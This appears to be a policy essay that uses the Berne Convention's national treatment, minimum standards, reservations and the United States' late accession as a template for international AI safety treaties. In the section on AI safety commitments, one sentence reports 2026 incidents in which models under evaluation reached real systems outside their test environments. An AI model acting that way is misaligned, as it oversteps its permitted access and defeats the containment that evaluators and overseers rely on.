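# National treatment and minimum standards as a template for AI safety agreements

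## Copyright, AI safety and the ways states can align their laws

National treatment and minimum standards are two rules that states write into treaties when their laws differ. National treatment requires each state to treat foreign persons or products no worse than its own. Minimum standards are protections or duties that every member must adopt, whatever its own law says, though it may go further. The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works, a copyright treaty that ten states signed in 1886, combines the two rules. It had 182 members by late 2025.

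Governments now face a related problem with artificial intelligence. Some have begun to regulate the most capable systems, but their rules differ and the systems cross borders easily. Could national treatment and minimum standards, the two rules that joined rival copyright systems, also work for AI safety agreements between states that distrust each other?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state that signs one usually becomes bound only when it ratifies the treaty, formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in parliament. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The United States acceded to the Berne Convention in November 1988, and the treaty took effect for it the following March. Many treaties also let a state make a reservation on joining, a declaration that it will not apply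 some provision or will apply it only in a changed form. Courts in some countries apply treaties directly, but elsewhere a publisher or an AI company acquires duties only when the legislature turns the treaty into national law.

### Why copyright stops at the border

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy a work and to let others copy, translate or perform it. The right is territorial. States enact and enforce it through national laws, as *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), a paper on attribution and language models, notes in passing. A French statute, for example, governs copying only in France. An author with readers in twenty countries has a separate copyright in each state that protects the work, rather than a single world copyright. *Universalism in International Copyright Law as Seen through the Lens of Marrakesh* (2022), a chapter on how far copyright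 has become one global system, calls this a "bundle of independent copyrights".

Before states made copyright treaties, many of those rights could be unenforceable abroad. A novelist had copyright at home, but a printer in another country could reprint and sell the book without asking or paying. Printers and readers in the copying country gained from this, so their government had little reason to stop it. As late as 1899, the Dutch publisher Albertus Willem Sijthoff, prominent in the trade in translated books, wrote to Queen Wilhelmina to oppose the Berne Convention because he feared its restrictions would stifle Dutch printing.

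There is also a principled case for leaving copyright to each state. The best balance between rewarding authors and giving the public access varies with a country's economy and culture. *Universalism in International Copyright Law as Seen through the Lens of Marrakesh* adds that copyright shapes a country's cultural life, which a sovereign state has a right to make decisions about. A country that imports most of its books may reasonably want weaker copyright than one that exports them, and a treaty between the two has to accommodate these deliberate differences.

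### What AI safety commitments cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power because the capabilities of the leading models change over time.

Few companies can afford to build such models, and most of those are American or Chinese. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), international governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The paper reports that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This concentration makes training easier to govern, but it helps much less with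 controlling a model once other people have a copy.

An AI safety commitment is a promise, voluntary or legally binding, about how a developer will handle the serious dangers of its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, survey the practices that such promises contain. Four of them matter most for a treaty:

- **Testing for dangerous capabilities.** Evaluators measure whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or help an attacker break into a network. Red teams, groups whose job is to make the model misbehave, search for what standard tests miss.
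- **Limits on release.** Many developers use if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of capability, then the company must add safeguards, hold back release or stop. In the version of Meta's framework that the survey covers, a "high" risk rating meant no release and a "critical" rating meant an end to development.
- **Protection of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.
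- **Incident reporting.** The developer records cases in which a system caused harm, directly or indirectly, and shares them with a regulator or with other companies.

Most of these promises are voluntary, though the European Union, California and South Korea have written parts of them into law. Companies also set different thresholds. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were unevenly fulfilled, and they found no standardised external audits to check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

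Strict rules of this kind still give a state only limited protection against models from elsewhere. The clearest case is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer in another country has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than with a closed model. Attackers can also use a closed model abroad to target computers across a border. Models may even cause harm before release. The World Internet Conference points to incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI and Anthropic models under evaluation reached real systems outside their test environments. A law on AI products sold at home would not have applied to a foreign developer's internal test.

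### Five ways to align national laws

Suppose strict state A protects a novel for 70 years after the author's death and lax state B for 20, and each state's novels are sold in the other. A novelist's protection abroad depends on how the two states have chosen to align their laws.

Under *material reciprocity*, a state gives foreigners only as much as their home state gives in return. B gives A's novelists 20 years, so A gives B's novelists 20, although A's own novelists get 70. This gives A some leverage, since B's authors do better abroad only if B strengthens its own law. It also takes a lot of work, because a judge in A must know B's statute before deciding the case, and a union of 182 members would contain 16,471 pairs of states whose laws somebody would have to compare.

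Under *national treatment*, a state gives foreign authors the same protection as its own, without comparing the two countries' laws. A gives B's novelists 70 years of copyright because it gives its own 70, while B gives A's novelists 20. Ricketson (2018), in *The International Framework for the Protection of Authors*, calls this the opposite of material reciprocity, since the foreign author receives as much or as little as local authors do. Courts apply the law they already know, but B gets the better bargain and A gives up its leverage over B.

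*Most-favoured-nation treatment* is a duty to give every member the best terms given to any other country, regardless of how a state treats its own authors. Suppose A has promised 30 years of copyright to authors from a third state, C, and nothing to other foreigners, while B has made no promises to anyone. B's novelists can then claim 30 years in A, even though A's novelists can claim nothing in B.

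Under *mutual recognition*, a state accepts another state's approval or test as if it were its own. The novel would then keep its home country's term abroad, so it would be protected for 20 years in A if it comes from B, and for 70 years in B if it comes from A. The European Union does something similar with orphan works, whose owners can't be found. When one member state classes a work as an orphan after a diligent search, the others accept the finding. The EU can do this partly because its members already share much of their copyright law. *Universalism in International Copyright Law as Seen through the Lens of Marrakesh* discusses a related rule for satellite broadcasts, under which the law of the country that sends the signal applies. It warns of a risk of "copyright havens" if states applied this rule worldwide without common substantive rules.

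*Harmonisation* replaces differing national rules with one common rule. If the states agree on a 50-year term, A must cut its term by 20 years and B must extend its term by 30. The German delegation wanted a uniform code when governments met in 1883 to plan the Berne Convention, but they chose the other approach.

The table sets out the results, with one further row for the Berne combination, using a minimum of 50 years.

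| Method | Years for B's novel in A | Years for A's novel in B |
|---|---|---|
| Material reciprocity | 20 | 20 |
| National treatment | 70 | 20 |
| Most-favoured-nation treatment | 30 | 0 |
| Mutual recognition | 20 | 70 |
| Harmonisation at 50 years | 50 | 50 |
| National treatment plus a 50-year minimum | 70 | 50 |

Some of these results change when the novel is replaced by an AI model, because copyright gives foreigners rights, while safety law mostly gives them duties. Suppose A requires a test for dangerous capabilities before release and B requires none. Under national treatment, A may require the test for B's models, provided that A's own companies face the same one. Literal reciprocity would have the perverse result that A admits B's models untested, because B does the same for A's. A most-favoured-nation clause would force A to extend to B, even if B is a rival, any exemption it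 had granted to an ally. Harmonisation would give both states the same test, if they could agree on one.

Under mutual recognition, A would accept B's clearance, which in this example certifies nothing. Even between two states that both test, this requires a good deal of trust, since the same model may get different results on different benchmarks and red-team tasks. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements in a category covering mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it is based on public documents and combines three different things, but it suggests that a treaty could not assume such arrangements already exist.

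### What minimum standards add

National treatment requires a state to treat foreign authors at least as well as its own, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A state that gives its own authors no protection can therefore deny it to foreign authors without breaking the rule. This is why Ricketson calls national treatment alone an "incomplete and uneven" means of protection.

A minimum standard closes the gap. *Floors and Ceilings in International Copyright Treaties* (2022) treats national treatment and substantive treaty obligations as the two pillars of the system. A member must protect foreign authors at least to the treaty's standard, whatever its national law provides. A foreign author can claim either the protection that a state gives its own authors or the treaty minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 50 years, that comes to 70 years in A and 50 in B.

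State B may keep a 20-year copyright term for its own novelists, because the Berne minimum applies only to works from other member countries. It would then be treating foreigners better than its own citizens. No article requires it to raise the domestic term, but the drafters expected political pressure to raise domestic protection, because few governments could defend the difference at home. Ricketson thinks that states do align their protection of domestic and foreign works in the vast majority of cases.

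How high to set the minimum is a separate choice between stricter obligations and wider membership. Opponents of a uniform code in the 1880s argued that lighter obligations would bring in more countries, and the size of the present membership gives their argument some support. A low minimum that nearly every state accepts may protect authors better overall than a high one that only a dozen accept.

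Both features are harder to carry over to AI safety. Weak AI regulation in B can harm people in A, whereas weak copyright protection in B costs A's authors only their income in B. A minimum that covered only B's treatment of foreigners would therefore be too narrow, since A needs B to test and secure the models of B's own companies, including models never sold in A. B's novelists might lobby for the longer copyright term that foreigners enjoy, but B's AI companies have no obvious reason to lobby for a stricter test. The case for a low minimum is also weaker, because a single state with lax AI rules could be the source of an open-weight release that reaches every member, while a state with lax copyright law costs authors only their royalties in that state.

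An AI safety treaty built on the Berne pattern of national treatment plus minimum standards would have to overcome these differences. The AI literature has barely developed the comparison with Berne, and no one appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, compares them on matters such as risk thresholds, regulations and types of agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes its models from nuclear energy: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Writing on AI does discuss the Berne Convention, but mostly in connection with who owns a model's output and whether developers may train on protected works.

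The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it places no obligations aimed at general-purpose models on its members.

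## How the Berne Convention worked and how its minimum rose, 1886 to 1971

### A code or a minimum

Writers and publishers began the work that led to the Berne Convention. In 1882 Paul Schmidt of the German publishers' guild proposed a "union of literary property" to a congress of the International Literary Association in Rome. His model was the new Postal Union, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents. The association drafted ten articles in Berne in September 1883, and the Swiss government sent the draft to other governments that December. Diplomats met in Berne each September from 1884 to 1886.

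At the first of these conferences, the German delegation asked whether the states should work towards a single copyright code instead of a convention based on national treatment. Its spokesman, Reichardt, accepted that a code might have to wait, because several governments had sent nobody and others were rewriting their copyright laws, but he wanted the conference to name it as a goal. The minutes record little support for starting on a code. D'Orelli, a law professor from Zurich, said that copyright laws reflected national character and were still changing. Louis Ruchonnet, a member of the Swiss government, feared that insisting on a code would long delay any general agreement. He proposed a convention that as many states as possible could join immediately, and expected uniformity to come later. The minutes appear in *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*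 (1986), a centenary history by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that now administers the treaty.

The conference followed Ruchonnet and reduced the code to two recommendations: that copyright should last for the author's life plus at least 30 years, and that states should move towards protecting translation as fully as copying. Francis Adams, the British delegate, told London in dispatches that the "essential object" was a text that as many states as possible would accept. The Hongkong Government Gazette printed the dispatches in October 1886.

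In his history of the Convention's first century, Sam Ricketson called the supporters of a code "universalists" and their opponents "pragmatists". Graeme Dinwoodie argues in *Universalism in International Copyright Law as Seen through the Lens of Marrakesh* that the pragmatists were in a sense universalists too, because they wanted copyright to reach as many countries as possible, while the code's supporters wanted the same rules in every country that joined. The minutes support this reading, since Ruchonnet made wide membership his immediate aim. The pragmatists also wanted a treaty that required something of its members. Numa Droz, the Swiss minister who chaired the conference, told its closing session that a treaty requiring no sacrifice would be unnecessary, because it would only record that the members' laws already agreed.

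Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia signed the Convention on 9 September 1886. According to WIPO's membership lists, nine of them became members in 1887, when the treaty took effect, and Liberia joined in 1908.

Some cautious states stayed out at first despite the low minimum. Lagerheim, the Swedish delegate, warned in 1885 that Sweden and Norway would not join if the treaty protected translations for the full term of copyright. The final text protected translations for only ten years, yet Norway joined only in 1896 and Sweden in 1904. The Netherlands sent a delegate to the conferences of 1884 and 1885 but did not join until 1912.

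### What members owe to foreign authors

The current version of the Convention dates from 1971, apart from an administrative amendment in 1979. Under its central rule, Article 5(1), an author has the rights that local law gives to local authors in every member country except the work's country of origin, along with "the rights specially granted by this Convention". The first part of the rule is national treatment and the second is the minimum.

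National treatment under this article covers rights that a state's laws "do now or may hereafter grant" to its own nationals. If Belgium lengthens copyright for Belgian novelists next year, French novelists benefit there too, without a new negotiation.

The country of origin is usually where the work first appears or, for an unpublished work, generally the author's own country. An author from outside the Union, as the members call themselves, can therefore gain protection by publishing first in a member state. The delegates argued about this in 1884. Dambach of Germany thought it would favour states that stayed outside and proposed protecting only nationals of member states. Louis Ulbach, a French delegate and president of the literary association, thought that experiencing the benefits might induce outsiders to join. The conference compromised by giving the right to the work's publisher.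 American authors later gained so much from first publication in member states that Britain obtained a protocol in 1914 to let members retaliate.

Article 5(2) bans formalities, which are steps such as registration or a printed notice that a country requires for copyright. Droz gave the practical reason in 1884. One country had just signed 25 copyright treaties, and its authors might have to register and deposit each book 25 times. The 1886 text required an author to complete only the formalities of the country of origin, though a foreign court could demand a certificate as proof. The present text drops that requirement and makes protection abroad independent of protection at home, so a work can lose its copyright in one country and keep it in another.

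Article 5(3) leaves protection in the country of origin to domestic law. The Convention therefore does not restrict how France treats novels by French authors that were first published in France.

States also need to allow some copying by schools, libraries and critics. Article 9(2) lets them permit copying without the author's consent if the exception meets three conditions, which lawyers call the *three-step test*. The exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. A law that lets a teacher photocopy two pages of a novel for a class would probably pass, but one that lets every school print its own copies of a textbook would probably fail, because schools are the textbook's normal market.

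Members may give authors more than the minimum. Under Article 19, an author can claim any greater protection that a member's legislation offers, and Article 20 lets groups of members make special agreements that go further than the Convention. In Ricketson's hypothetical examples, a group of states could agree to protect each other's poems for the author's life plus 100 years, but could not agree to protect each other's computer programs for only 25 years, because this would fall below the Convention's minimum.

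The Convention also sets a few maximums on protection. In *Floors and Ceilings in International Copyright Treaties*, Jane Ginsburg points to Article 2(8), which excludes news of the day and bare press facts from protection, and Article 10(1), which permits fair quotation. Most of the commentators she surveys think members must allow quotation from foreign works, although hardly any EU member has written the rule fully into its law. These provisions allow basic information to circulate across borders even when a state would like to protect it.

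Enforcement is the Convention's weakest part. An author who thinks her copyright has been infringed sues in the courts of the country where it happened and gets the remedies that country's law provides. If the law breaches the Convention, Article 33 lets another member take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of this article when it joins, and no member has ever brought a case under it. States had no procedure they were willing to use until trade law supplied one in the 1990s.

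The 1886 treaty set up an International Bureau in Switzerland to collect information, carry out studies and publish a periodical, with a budget of at most 60,000 francs a year. The Bureau had no power to enforce the treaty and carried out no inspections. Private parties detected most violations, since an author or publisher could usually find a pirated edition in a bookshop. They would find it much harder to detect a skipped safety test inside an AI company.

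### A French novel in a state with weaker law

State B, the lax state in the earlier examples, ends copyright 20 years after the author's death. Suppose it also requires registration and lets anyone translate a book ten years after publication. Two novelists each publish a book in 2000 and die in 2010. One is a citizen of B and publishes there, and the other is French and publishes in Paris.

The local novelist has copyright in B only if she registered. Even then, anyone may translate her book after the ten years, and her copyright expires at the end of 2030. Under Article 5(3), B's domestic law governs all of this.

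B must treat the French novel differently. The author has copyright there without registering, because Article 5(2) bans formalities. Under Article 8 she controls translations for as long as copyright in the original lasts. Article 7(1) sets the general minimum term at the author's life plus 50 years, so her heirs can object to an unauthorised edition in B until the end of 2060. French law protects the book in France until the end of 2080, but B does not have to match that term.

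If a printer in B reissues both novels in 2040, the local one is free to use and the French one is an infringement.

Article 7(8) makes an exception to national treatment for the length of copyright. Suppose a novelist from a third member, C, sells her book in France. C protects books for 50 years after the author's death, and France protects them for 70. National treatment alone would give her the French term. Under the *comparison of terms*, France protects the book for no longer than its country of origin does, unless French law provides otherwise, so her French copyright may end after 50 years.

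The exception is a remnant of material reciprocity and goes back to the German delegation of 1884, which thought it unfair for a work to be protected longer abroad than at home. The French and Swiss replied that plain national treatment was simpler, since judges would not have to learn the laws of every other country. The committee's first vote was a tie, and the German position later won by six votes to three. Lagerheim said Sweden could not have joined a union that made it protect works whose copyright had expired in their country of origin. Ulbach complained that the conference had rejected France's generosity in offering foreign authors more than their countries gave French ones.

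The exception also gives strict states back a little of the leverage they lose under national treatment. If C wants its novelists to have 70 years of protection in France, it can lengthen its own term.

### Why domestic law followed

In the example of the two novels, B's government would have to explain why a French author's family can collect royalties until 2060 while a local family loses them in 2030. Ginsburg reports that the drafters expected this kind of pressure on domestic law.

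Much of the pressure comes before a state joins. Ricketson notes that governments will consider whether they can accept the Convention's standards in domestic law before they commit. In Britain's case, Adams warned London in 1884 that British copyright law was keeping the country out of the new union, and he urged the government to change it. He recalled that in 1880 Britain's delegates could not sign a parcel convention that nearly twenty countries accepted, because Britain had no inland parcel post. Parliament amended the copyright law in 1886, and Britain signed the copyright treaty that September.

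National treatment then helps to spread each improvement. A legislature that wants to help local authors by giving them a new right generally has to give it to authors from every other member too, except where the Convention allows a comparison between countries' laws, as it does for the length of protection.

The pressure has not stopped the United States from making its own authors register before they can sue, although the country cannot put the same condition on foreign works that the Convention protects. Ricketson cites Ginsburg's observation that a country's size affects whether such a policy is worthwhile. Americans mostly read and watch American works, so a rule for domestic works alone still covers much of what the public uses. Australians mostly use foreign works, so if Australia weakened copyright only for its own authors, those authors would lose income and the public would gain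 little.

It is hard to say how far the Convention itself brought domestic and foreign protection into line. The 1886 treaty admitted only states that already protected authors' rights at home, so the early members had the least to change. Governments also had domestic reasons to strengthen copyright as their publishing industries grew. The British case is good evidence that the prospect of joining could speed up reform, but Britain had many authors to protect abroad and may not be typical.

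In AI safety, the same arrangement could have the opposite effect, because a state that tested foreign models to the treaty standard but exempted its own would give its companies an advantage they would want to keep.

### How the minimum rose

The founders expected to revise the treaty. The German code had failed partly because delegates thought agreement would grow over time, and the 1886 text provided for conferences to "perfect the system of the Union". WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention* describes the later aims as new rights, higher and more uniform protection, and enough flexibility for special cases. The table lists the main changes.

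| Conference | Main changes to the protection of foreign works |
|---|---|
| Berne, 1886 | Translation right for ten years; performance rights for plays and some music |
| Paris, 1896 | Translation right for the full term if an authorised translation appears within ten years |
| Berlin, 1908 | End of formalities; full translation right; rights over adaptation, film and mechanical music |
| Rome, 1928 | Rights over broadcasting; moral rights |
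| Brussels, 1948 | Binding minimum term of life plus 50 years; right of public recitation |
| Stockholm, 1967 | General right of reproduction; three-step test |
| Paris, 1971 | Stockholm's main text with different concessions to developing countries |

The first minimum was low. The 1886 treaty set no minimum length for copyright as a whole, so foreign authors received the local term, but no longer than the term in their home country. Because German law did not treat photographs as works of art, members had to protect them only if their own law already did. A closing protocol declared that making and selling music boxes and other mechanical instruments that played copyrighted tunes did not infringe copyright. The Berlin conference reversed this in 1908 by giving composers a right over mechanical reproduction.

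Members took longer to agree on how long copyright should last. The Berlin text set life plus 50 years as the normal term but let members keep shorter ones. Members made this term binding only in 1948, although the French delegation had said in 1884 that it preferred it to the 30 years the conference recommended. Moral rights, added at Rome in 1928, include an author's right to be named and to object to harmful distortions of the work.

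The table shows that the Convention contained no general right to stop others from copying a work until 1967, even though that right is the core of copyright. The Convention could work without it because members' own laws already gave authors this right, and national treatment extended it to foreigners. The minimum mattered most on points where national laws differed, such as translation.

Ricketson gives two reasons why early members could keep agreeing. Most were European states, or former colonies such as Australia and Canada, at similar stages of development. New norms on some subjects, such as mechanical music in 1908 and broadcasting in 1928, also moved quickly from national acceptance into the treaty, and a common rule is much easier to write when most parties already favour it.

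The revision conferences were still late. The founders wanted the first revision within four to six years of the treaty taking effect, and it took nine. The Rome conference met ten years late, mainly because of the First World War, and the Brussels conference thirteen years late. These delays did authors limited harm, since novels were much the same kind of work in 1948 as in 1928. Twenty years between revisions would be far too long for a treaty that specified tests for AI models.

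### Reservations and old texts

Each revision produced a new text, but a member that disliked the higher minimum could decline to ratify the new text and stay in the Union, bound by an older one. Members therefore had different obligations towards one another. In 1986, WIPO counted 48 countries that had accepted the whole of the 1971 text and ten more that had accepted only its administrative and final clauses.

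Reservations gave states a narrower way to avoid new rules. The Berlin text of 1908 let a state join while keeping selected rules from the earlier treaties. The Rome conference limited new members to one reservation, which let them keep the old rule on translation for translations into their own languages. Existing members could keep the reservations they already had.

Mexico used the translation option when it joined in 1967, replacing the modern article on translation with the 1886 rule as amended in 1896, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. A foreign author could therefore lose control over Spanish translations in Mexico if no authorised one appeared within ten years. Australia made a milder statement in 1969, accepting the article on public performance on the understanding that it could still legislate against copyright owners who abused their monopoly.

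Under the present text, if a country has a translation reservation, other members may limit translation protection for works from that country to what the country itself gives. The Convention thus again allows reciprocity instead of national treatment when a state accepts less than the full obligations.

The arrangement was untidy, but it let the strict states move ahead without waiting for the reluctant ones. When Mexican publishers translated a French author's novel without permission, she lost only her Mexican royalties. It would be harder for an AI treaty to leave a member on an outdated text, because the harm might not be so limited.

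### Concessions to developing countries

The dispute that ended the series of revisions had a precedent in 1884, when the Haitian delegate, Louis-Joseph Janvier, asked the conference to let newspapers and journals reproduce scientific articles from abroad. He argued that young nations needed new findings in medicine, chemistry and physics more urgently than foreign literature. His proposal lost by eight votes to one. Reichardt answered that poorer countries could borrow scientific results under another provision, and that free use of whole scientific works was not a practical basis for legislation.

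By 1967 many former colonies had become independent members, and the same argument had far more votes behind it. Developing countries needed textbooks and translations that their schools could afford, and rich countries owned most of the copyrights. The Stockholm conference adopted a protocol that allowed developing countries to shorten copyright terms and to grant *compulsory licences* for translation, reproduction and broadcasting. Under a compulsory licence, the state lets someone use a work without the owner's consent, normally for payment.

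According to Ricketson, no delegation openly opposed the protocol at the conference, but several developed countries then declined to accept it, perhaps under pressure from large publishers. The protocol was an integral part of the Stockholm text, so a state that disliked the concessions had good reason to reject the new rights as well. By December 1967, five months after the conference, the Union's permanent committee was already discussing the problem. Only six states ever accepted the whole text, and two of them were outside the Union. That left it one short of the five member ratifications it needed, so its substantive articles never took effect.

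Governments met again in Paris in July 1971. They kept the main articles from Stockholm and replaced the protocol with an appendix that gave developing countries much less. The appendix gives them no general permission to shorten copyright terms. A developing country may license a translation for teaching, scholarship or research, usually after three years, if the owner has not published one in the local language. It may also license reprints for teaching, normally after five years, but after three for science and technology and seven for fiction. The licensee must pay fair compensation and generally cannot export the copies.

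The Paris text took effect in 1974. At Stockholm in 1967, delegates had unanimously agreed to concessions that their governments would not ratify. The Paris text was acceptable to the copyright exporters because it removed most of what the importers had won at Stockholm.

Ricketson writes that no country was aggrieved enough to leave the Convention over this dispute, but WIPO's records give some reason for caution. Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, withdrew with effect from 1970, between the two conferences, and returned in 1976 under the Paris text. The timing is consistent with the view that concessions mattered to poor members, but it doesn't prove that the dispute caused the withdrawal. Haiti, whose delegate had lost the vote in 1884, had left in 1943, Indonesia in 1960 and Syria in 1962.

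Departures remained rare, and membership grew from 76 in 1986, by WIPO's count, to 182 by late 2025. More than half of the present members joined after 1986, when the minimum already included protection for 50 years after the author's death, a ban on formalities and a long list of rights. The growth is therefore weaker evidence that undemanding rules attract members than it first appears. The low minimum of 1886 helps to explain how nine states with different laws could start a union, but decolonisation, WIPO's recruiting efforts and trade pressure also helped to bring in another hundred under a much higher minimum.

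### Why the text has stood still since 1971

Any change to the Convention's substantive articles needs a unanimous vote. The 1886 treaty required the consent of every country in the Union. Article 27(3) of the present text requires "unanimity of the votes cast", which is slightly easier to meet because a member can abstain without blocking the change. A single vote against, from any member, still defeats it.

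Because changes required unanimity, a small state could accept the minimum in 1886 without fearing that a majority of larger states would later raise it. The same rule now stops members that think life plus 50 years is too long from shortening it while any other member objects, and Article 20 prevents them from agreeing on a shorter term among themselves. The minimum can therefore rise among willing states much more easily than it can fall.

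The veto cannot be the whole reason for the standstill, because members revised the Convention several times under the unanimity rule before 1971. Ricketson also compares Berne with the Paris Convention of 1883, a sister treaty on patents and trademarks that has no unanimity rule. Its members have not revised it since 1958, and a series of conferences between 1980 and 1984 failed. He puts more weight on the growth in numbers and the division between rich and poor countries. Fifteen member states took part in the Berlin conference of 1908 and 35 in the Brussels conference of 1948, while a conference today could involve more than 180. Companies and civil society groups now also take part, which gives more interests a voice and makes agreement slower.

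After the near failure of 1967, many governments preferred to leave the text alone. When WIPO began work in 1991 on newer subjects, including computer programs, it planned an optional protocol instead of a full revision. This became the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, a separate agreement under Article 20. It requires its parties to follow the main Berne rules and adds protection for software and for works that people share online. By 2018 it had 96 parties, while the Berne Convention had 176. Members that wanted higher standards could adopt them without the others' consent, but authors could not claim the new rights in the 80 or so Berne countries outside the treaty.

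## How the United States stayed out until 1989 and what was done about it

The United States sent delegates to the Berne conference of 1885 but only an observer to the signing in 1886, and it was still outside the convention when members last revised it in 1971. In the century after the signing, Berne members protected many American books anyway, gave themselves the power to retaliate, and helped write a second treaty with easier terms. When the United States joined in 1989, Congress changed American copyright law only as much as it thought the convention required.

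### Why a book importer had little reason to join

The first federal copyright statute, in 1790, protected American authors and expressly left Americans free to reprint books that foreigners had written and published abroad. A Philadelphia printer could sell the latest Dickens novel without asking or paying him. The country imported far more literature than it exported, most of it from England, so recognising foreign copyright would have sent more royalties abroad than it brought in. Tariffs of up to 25 per cent on imported books further encouraged reprinting, as the economist B. Zorina Khan noted in a 2002 study reproduced in the *Report on Intellectual Property Rights* (2024). Some other book-importing countries regarded unauthorised copying as a cheap way to spread learning, according to *Development of the Berne International Copyright Convention*, a 1990 law review comment.

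Authors including Harriet Beecher Stowe and Henry Wadsworth Longfellow lobbied for international copyright, and Congress received petitions for it on more than 100 occasions up to 1875, according to Khan (2024) in *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America*. From the 1830s, their main opponents were American book publishers. Rothchild (2024) explains in *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* that the publishers did not want to pay negotiated royalties to British authors, and wanted even less to face new competition in their own market.

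The printing trades also had an interest. The United States replied to the draft treaty of 1883 that books concerned papermakers, type founders, printers and binders as well as authors, and that customs duties would complicate any agreement. WIPO lists this among the less enthusiastic replies.

Foreign authors earned some money in America even without copyright there. By the 1840s the leading publishers had largely stopped reprinting authors whom one of them had already paid. *Courtesy Paratexts* (Spoo, 2017) describes this "courtesy of the trade" as an informal way to limit destructive competition over uncopyrighted works. The publisher paid the author for early sheets of the book and could sell its claim to another firm. Rivals that ignored the custom risked a price war, but the courts would not enforce the custom. In 1865 two firms went to court over an edition of Dickens whose publishing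 rights were worth about $30,000. The judge refused to protect the claim because doing so would have contradicted the settled policy of Congress.

### The 1891 Act and its printing rule

The Chace Act of 1891 opened American copyright to authors living abroad, generally on condition that their country gave Americans copyright on substantially the same basis as its own citizens. The president proclaimed which countries qualified, starting with Belgium, Britain, France and Switzerland in July 1891. The United States thus offered national treatment one country at a time, to states that offered it in return, whereas a Berne member owed it to every other member. It also made separate treaties, including with China in 1903 and Japan in 1905. Orrin Hatch, a senator from Utah who helped negotiate the law under which the country eventually joined Berne, lists these treaties in his history of American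 policy, *Better Late Than Never* (1989).

Printers' unions and printing firms obtained a concession in the 1891 Act, the *manufacturing clause*. To get American copyright, a foreign author had to register the book, publish it in the United States no later than in its home country, and have it printed from type set in the United States or plates made from such type. A London publisher therefore had to arrange an American edition before knowing whether a novel would sell at home. If the publisher waited to find out, any American printer could copy the book.

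Some authors looked for ways around the law. The biologist Thomas Huxley arranged to write with an American co-author because otherwise, he said, the work "would be pillaged at once". Stowe proposed a partnership with the English novelist Elizabeth Gaskell so that each could secure copyright in her own country for both of them.

The United States could not join the Berne Convention because of its own manufacturing clause and registration rules. The convention restricted formalities such as registration from the start and banned them in 1908.

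### Whether reprinting paid

In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay*, Khan (2004) studied the American book market from 1790 to 1920, using copyright registrations, lawsuits, and a major publisher's accounts. Campaigners for international copyright had argued that cheap reprints of Scott and Dickens undercut American authors. Khan tested this with 2,658 book prices from 1832 to 1858. After allowing for the type of work, its cost, and other factors, she found that American books sold for less than foreign ones.

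This result does not settle the question, since competition from reprints could have pushed American prices down. Readers may also have preferred European authors and paid more for them. Khan also argued in the *Report on Intellectual Property Rights* that if reprints had hurt American authors, those authors would have had to accept lower royalties and worse contracts, but their royalties and terms improved over time.

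In another dataset, of 1,367 literary authors, Khan found no evidence that the lack of international copyright discouraged Americans from writing for a living. Foreigners made up two-thirds of bestselling fiction authors between 1790 and 1829, but their share fell gradually. Americans wrote two of the top ten bestsellers in 1895 and nine in 1910. That jump came soon after the 1891 Act, but Khan leaves open whether the law or the growth of the home market caused it. Schoolbooks depended less on the law, because Americans wrote most of them from an early date.

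The last dataset, 1,500 observations of profit margins from 1832 to 1858, showed no sign that the lack of legal copyright in foreign works hurt publishers. Khan concluded that the United States benefited from piracy, and that its choice of copyright law depended on its level of economic development.

Her evidence is strongest for the middle of the century. The price and profit data stop a generation before the 1891 Act, so they cannot show whether reprinting was still profitable in the 1880s. She also found drawbacks, as publishers raced to publish the same book first and authors moved abroad temporarily to qualify for copyright.

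In 1988 the commerce secretary, William Verity, told a Senate hearing that when nations take each other's works, "all of them are net losers". Khan's findings suggest that the United States was not a net loser for much of the nineteenth century. Foreign governments could appeal to Americans' sense of fairness, but they would have struggled to show that the policy was harming the United States.

### The back door and the 1914 Protocol

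The Convention's rule on first publication let American publishers benefit from Berne without their government joining it. Under Article 6 of the *1908 Berne Convention*, an author from a non-member country who first published in one member country had the Convention's rights in all the others. Same-day publication at home was allowed, so an American firm could obtain copyright in every member country by releasing a book in New York and Toronto on the same day. This route became known as the "back door" to Berne.

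British authors had no similar way to get copyright in the United States. The Board of Trade complained in *The Copyright Act, 1911*, a memorandum to the British government's lawyers, that American books needed only simultaneous publication in a country such as Britain or Canada to be protected, while English-language books had to be printed and bound in the United States to get copyright there.

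Canada also complained that its printers had to respect foreign copyrights, because Britain had brought its colonies into the Union in 1887, while their American competitors could reprint the same books freely. Canada had little to gain from protection abroad. It registered only 574 copyrights in 1886, and few of its authors had an international reputation, according to *We Are All Developing Countries*. Much of the harm from America's absence therefore fell on Canada, which had barely any copyright industry.

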